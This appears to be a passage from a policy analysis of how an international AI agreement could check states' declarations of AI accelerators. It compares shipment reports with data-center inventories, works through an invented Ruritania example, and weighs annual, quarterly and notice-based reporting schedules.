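But the agency needs declarations most for the sites it can't see. Scher and Thiergart warn that 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each might together carry out a training run that would otherwise need 100,000 H100s in one place. Each data center would draw only about 6 megawatts.

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, which exempts almost all individuals but includes many universities and small companies. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also favor a low threshold for registration. They argue that a registry would cost little to run and that governments could later extend oversight to the registered chips if the chips turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

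A low reporting threshold for shipments and a high one for sites would produce false alarms. If companies reported every shipment of 16 or more accelerators, but sites submitted inventories only if they held at least 1,000, chips sent to smaller sites would appear to be missing. The Additional Protocol avoids a similar problem with unrefined uranium by having states report a combined total for their smaller holdings. An AI agreement could likewise require an entry for each large site and one national total for the rest.

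### Matching shipments with inventories

With these definitions, the agency can reconcile the two sets of reports:

*Unexplained difference = opening inventory + arrivals − departures − retirements − closing inventory*

Arrivals include chips from the country's own factories. Chips are counted individually, so an account of them has no measurement error, unlike an account of uranium dissolved in a tank, and the difference should in principle be zero.

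In an invented example, Ruritania declares 200,000 accelerators on 31 December 2028, with none in storage. During 2029 it receives 100,000 and retires 5,000. On 31 December 2029, it declares 280,000.

| | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 200,000 |
| Arrivals | +100,000 |
| Departures | 0 |
| Retirements | −5,000 |
| Expected closing inventory | 295,000 |
| Declared closing inventory | 280,000 |
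| Unexplained difference | 15,000 |

The agency asks about the 15,000 chips. Ruritania replies that 9,000 are in two warehouses because the data center they are meant for has no electricity yet, and that it left them out because the form covered installed chips. Inspectors visit the warehouses and find the 9,000, but the other 6,000 are still missing.

Chips do pile up before they are installed. Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2025 that the company might have chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in because it lacked powered buildings. Epoch AI assumes that chips start work between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia records the sale. If Ruritania receives 25,000 accelerators a quarter, it could have 12,500 to 50,000 waiting at any time, far more than the 6,000 that are missing. A constant backlog would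 cancel out, because the opening and closing inventories would both omit it, but the backlog tends to grow in a growing industry. The inventory should therefore cover every accelerator in the country, including those in storage, in transit or under repair.

Reconciliation works only if the declarations are honest. Ruritania could hide the 6,000 missing chips by, for example, reporting 11,000 retirements instead of 5,000. Scher and colleagues guard against this by treating broken and surplus chips as working ones until the agency has certified their destruction.

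Ruritania could also declare all 295,000 chips, including the missing ones. The figures would balance, and only an inspection could reveal the lie. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors look for a random sample of the declared chips. About 2 percent of the declared serial numbers would belong to missing chips, so a random sample of 150 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. Inspectors would have to read the serial numbers from the chips rather than from labels.

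A false opening inventory is the hardest false declaration to catch. If Ruritania had 210,000 accelerators in 2028 and declared 200,000, the hidden 10,000 would never enter the calculation. Aarne and Petrie expect governments to begin with a census based on chip makers' records, and Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records. Scher and colleagues' draft gives states 120 days to register every cluster above the threshold, compared with 180 days for an initial nuclear declaration. However, their implementation plan has states register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but allows two years for the rest.

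### When the missing chips show up

Suppose someone removed the 6,000 accelerators from a Ruritanian data center on 1 February 2029, and the 9,000 in the warehouses arrived that autumn. If Ruritania sends inventories every quarter, the agency sees this:

| Quarter of 2029 | Arrivals | Retirements | Expected | Declared | New difference | Inventory due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 25,000 | 0 | 225,000 | 219,000 | 6,000 | 30 May 2029 |
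| April–June | 25,000 | 5,000 | 239,000 | 239,000 | 0 | 29 August 2029 |
| July–September | 25,000 | 0 | 264,000 | 264,000 | 0 | 29 November 2029 |
| October–December | 25,000 | 0 | 289,000 | 280,000 | 9,000 | 1 March 2030 |

The loss of the 6,000 chips becomes apparent by 30 May 2029, 118 days after their removal. With an annual inventory due on 15 May, it would become apparent in May 2030, after 468 days. Quarterly shipment reports would not help in the meantime, because the agency would have no new inventory to compare them with.

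The annual inventory would also combine the two differences into one gap of 15,000 accelerators. Ruritania could truthfully attribute 9,000 of them to warehouse delays and hope that the agency assumed the same about the rest. In the quarterly figures, the difference of 6,000 appears months before the warehouses start to fill.

How much the extra 350 days matter depends on how large a training run the treaty allows. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most their treaty would allow for a training run. At the same rate, 6,000 H100s would need about two days, so neither annual nor quarterly inventories could reveal the missing chips in time. The same 6,000 chips would take more than five years to reach a limit of 10²⁷, which Koopmanschap and Barten found in two other proposals, so even annual inventories would be fast enough. The choice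 of schedule matters most for limits in between. For example, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 195 days, ending well after the quarterly inventory was due but long before the annual one.

### Reasons to keep two separate reports

Comparing shipments with inventories is more informative if chip makers and server companies supply the shipment figures and data-center operators supply the inventory figures. A government could instead send one combined table each year with its opening stock, arrivals, retirements and closing stock. That would be simpler, but if one office prepares the whole table, it will nearly always balance, because the office can adjust one figure to fit the others.

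Scher and colleagues make a similar argument for checking declared clusters against sales records. They expect even secret government projects to have bought their chips through channels that leave a trace. Baker and colleagues suggest suppliers of other specialized data-center components as another source. If Ruritania bought cooling equipment for 50 megawatts of computers but declared only 20 megawatts, inspectors would have reason to ask where the rest of the equipment went.

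Much of the shipment data already exists. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's estimates, report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to an owner. But the data centers that Epoch AI had identified held only about 15 percent of the chips. Sales data can show who owns most accelerators, but someone still has to declare their locations.

The word "traced" overstates how certain these estimates are. Epoch AI infers many of its ownership shares from Nvidia's revenue, analysts' estimates and companies' spending, and it does not explicitly model chips smuggled into mainland China. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could account for much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unexplained, and they treat that million as an approximate limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit would be too low if some of the 15.7 million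 were secretly resold. Chip makers' records, with serial numbers, would give a much better figure.

Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centers, but they emphasize chips and question how much effort should go into data centers. They argue that a state could easily hide a site with 5,000 accelerators, that most data centers contain no AI chips, and that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor directly. Some sites also run classified government networks, so states would resist inspections there. These are good arguments against relying on searches for hidden buildings, but not against asking operators which accelerators they have.

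More seriously, the two sources may not be independent. Aarne and Petrie warn that governments may be able to make companies under their control falsify records. Ruritania can pressure its own cloud companies, but it would have trouble changing a foreign chip maker's sales records. A country that makes its own accelerators could falsify both sets of records. For that case, Scher and colleagues would monitor the factories, including those that make memory, and halt production wherever monitoring wasn't possible. Foreign memory suppliers could then provide an outside check. A country that imported 800,000 memory stacks should be able to account for about 100,000 accelerators if each uses eight.

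### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The Additional Protocol adds to a safeguards agreement that already gives the Agency faster information about the main nuclear facilities. Data centers have no comparable international system, so an annual accelerator inventory would be the main record.

Scher and Thiergart judge that governments could build a registry of chip owners and locations in less than a year, given enough political will. Inspectors could then count chips at declared sites, and cameras could record removals between visits. The treaty should not copy the Additional Protocol's ban on systematic checks of declarations, because an AI agency would have nothing like the IAEA's routine inspections of nuclear material to fall back on.

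Accelerators also move and change owners more easily than most nuclear equipment. A company could declare 8,000 chips at one site on 30 December, truck them to another and declare them again on 2 January. A common inventory date and a list of serial numbers would expose the double count. Resale can lead to an undercount. When a large cloud company replaces its old accelerators, it may record them as retired even though a smaller company has bought them. If only destroyed chips count as retired, the seller has to report a shipment and the buyer has to add the chips to its inventory.

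Rented computing is harder to fit into either report. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier AI developers don't own the chips they use, and that virtually all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity belongs to their cloud partners. If only owners filed inventories, two of the most important developers might have almost nothing to declare. A Ruritanian company could also train a large model on rented accelerators in Exportania without any accelerator entering Ruritania.

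Operators could list their largest customers in each inventory, but an inventory dated 31 December would leave out a customer who rented 20,000 accelerators from August to October. A report on use therefore has to cover a period. Each quarter, the operator could state how many chip-hours each large customer used, which for this customer would total about 44 million over the three months. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements and find that seven include a registry of chip locations, while five include some reporting on how computing is used. Customers could still split their work among several accounts or companies, so the operator would also need to know who controlled each one.

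The last difference is that a power reactor takes years to build, whereas AI companies can multiply their computing capacity in one year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. If a country's stock grew at that rate, it would be about 50 percent larger than the figure in its annual inventory by the day that inventory was due, and nearly five times that figure just before the next one was due. With quarterly inventories, the stock would be about 20 to 60 percent above the latest figure.

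OpenAI is an extreme case, and few countries are likely to add computing capacity as fast. Shipment reports would also reveal most of the growth, since new chips have to be shipped from a supplier. But they would be less reliable for showing which sites had grown, so an inspector choosing where to go would be relying on an old inventory.

### Three possible schedules

The simplest option is to copy the Additional Protocol's schedule, with shipment reports due 60 days after each quarter ends and data-center inventories due every 15 May. Governments could instead make both reports quarterly. Or they could keep quarterly shipment reports but require only an initial inventory, after which an operator would have 14 days to notify the agency whenever a site opened, closed, or gained or lost at least 1,000 accelerators.

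To compare the workload, suppose Ruritania has 50 declared sites. Ten are expanding, and each of those ten makes six changes a year that are large enough to require a notice. Each option also requires four national shipment reports a year.

| | Nuclear split | Both quarterly | Quarterly shipments and site notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting lag for a change at a site | 135 to 499 days | 60 to 151 days | Up to 14 days, if the operator sends a notice |
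| Site reports a year in the example | 50 | 200 | 60 |
| When the 6,000 missing chips show up | 15 May 2030 | 30 May 2029 | Possibly never |
| What a leak would reveal | Old totals for each site | Recent totals for each site | Expansions almost as they happen |
| Easiest way to cheat | Remove chips after one count and return them before the next | The same, but with four counts a year | Send no notice |

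Site notices are the fastest option when operators are honest, but the weakest against an operator who secretly removes chips. An operator who removes 6,000 chips already on the site will not send a notice, and without another full inventory the agency has no later count to compare with the first. The agency could still notice new chips that never arrived. If a server maker reported sending 6,000 accelerators to a site and the site sent no notice, the agency would know something was wrong soon after the quarterly shipment report.

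An annual count would close much of this gap. Ruritania would then send 110 site reports a year, still far fewer than 200. But if the count always took place on 31 December, an operator could bring the missing chips back for a few days each winter. The agency could prevent this by choosing the date afterward, for instance by asking in November what each site had held on 17 August. Operators would need to keep daily records, which large cloud companies probably do anyway to manage their equipment. The published proposals discussed here don't include this idea. It would work best with inspections, since an operator who falsified every day's records could give a consistent false answer for any date.

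The advance notices and 90-day registers in the draft by Scher and colleagues are stricter than any of the three schedules. They make sense for a treaty with a training limit that 6,000 chips could exceed in two days, but would be hard to justify for an agreement meant only to show roughly how much computing power each country has.

Companies are likely to resist the faster schedules because of what the reports would reveal. The IAEA met the same objection when Committee 24 discussed factory output. Rosenthal and colleagues record that Brazil considered production figures sensitive and wanted states to be able to withhold them. Belgium was willing to declare capacity but thought companies would be reluctant to disclose actual production. The committee settled for a vaguer description of each factory's scale.

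An AI agreement couldn't use that compromise, because the agency can't reconcile rough figures. If Ruritania rounded its inventory to the nearest 50,000, it would declare 300,000 accelerators, and the rounding would hide the 6,000 missing ones. The agency would need exact numbers and would have to keep them confidential. Japan pointed out during the nuclear talks that the Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality, and the final protocol requires rules on handling secrets, staff employment and breaches of confidentiality.

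Governments may worry even more about revealing the locations of their most important data centers to rivals. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. As a precedent for limiting who sees the locations, they mention the 1991 START I treaty on nuclear weapons, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their declared weapons sites in a classified agreement. This kept the locations from the public, but each country still gave them to the rival whose missiles could strike them. The largest AI campuses are already visible from space, so declaring them reveals little. Smaller sites are more sensitive, and a government could reasonably ask to declare the chips there to the agency without sharing the addresses with other states.

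Workload is a weaker objection to quarterly inventories for data centers than for nuclear sites. Ruritania's safeguards office would have to ask dozens of laboratories and factories about their work, while a cloud company should be able to list its accelerators from its own database. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so they would do much of the reporting and could automate it. Smaller operators would find four reports a year harder, but each one's stock matters less. A treaty could therefore require quarterly inventories from sites with more than 10,000 accelerators and annual ones from the rest, plus a notice whenever a smaller site grew past that threshold. A state could spread its chips over many sites of 9,000 to avoid quarterly reporting. The shipment reports would still show where the chips had gone, and a sudden cluster of sites just below the threshold would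 be easy to spot.
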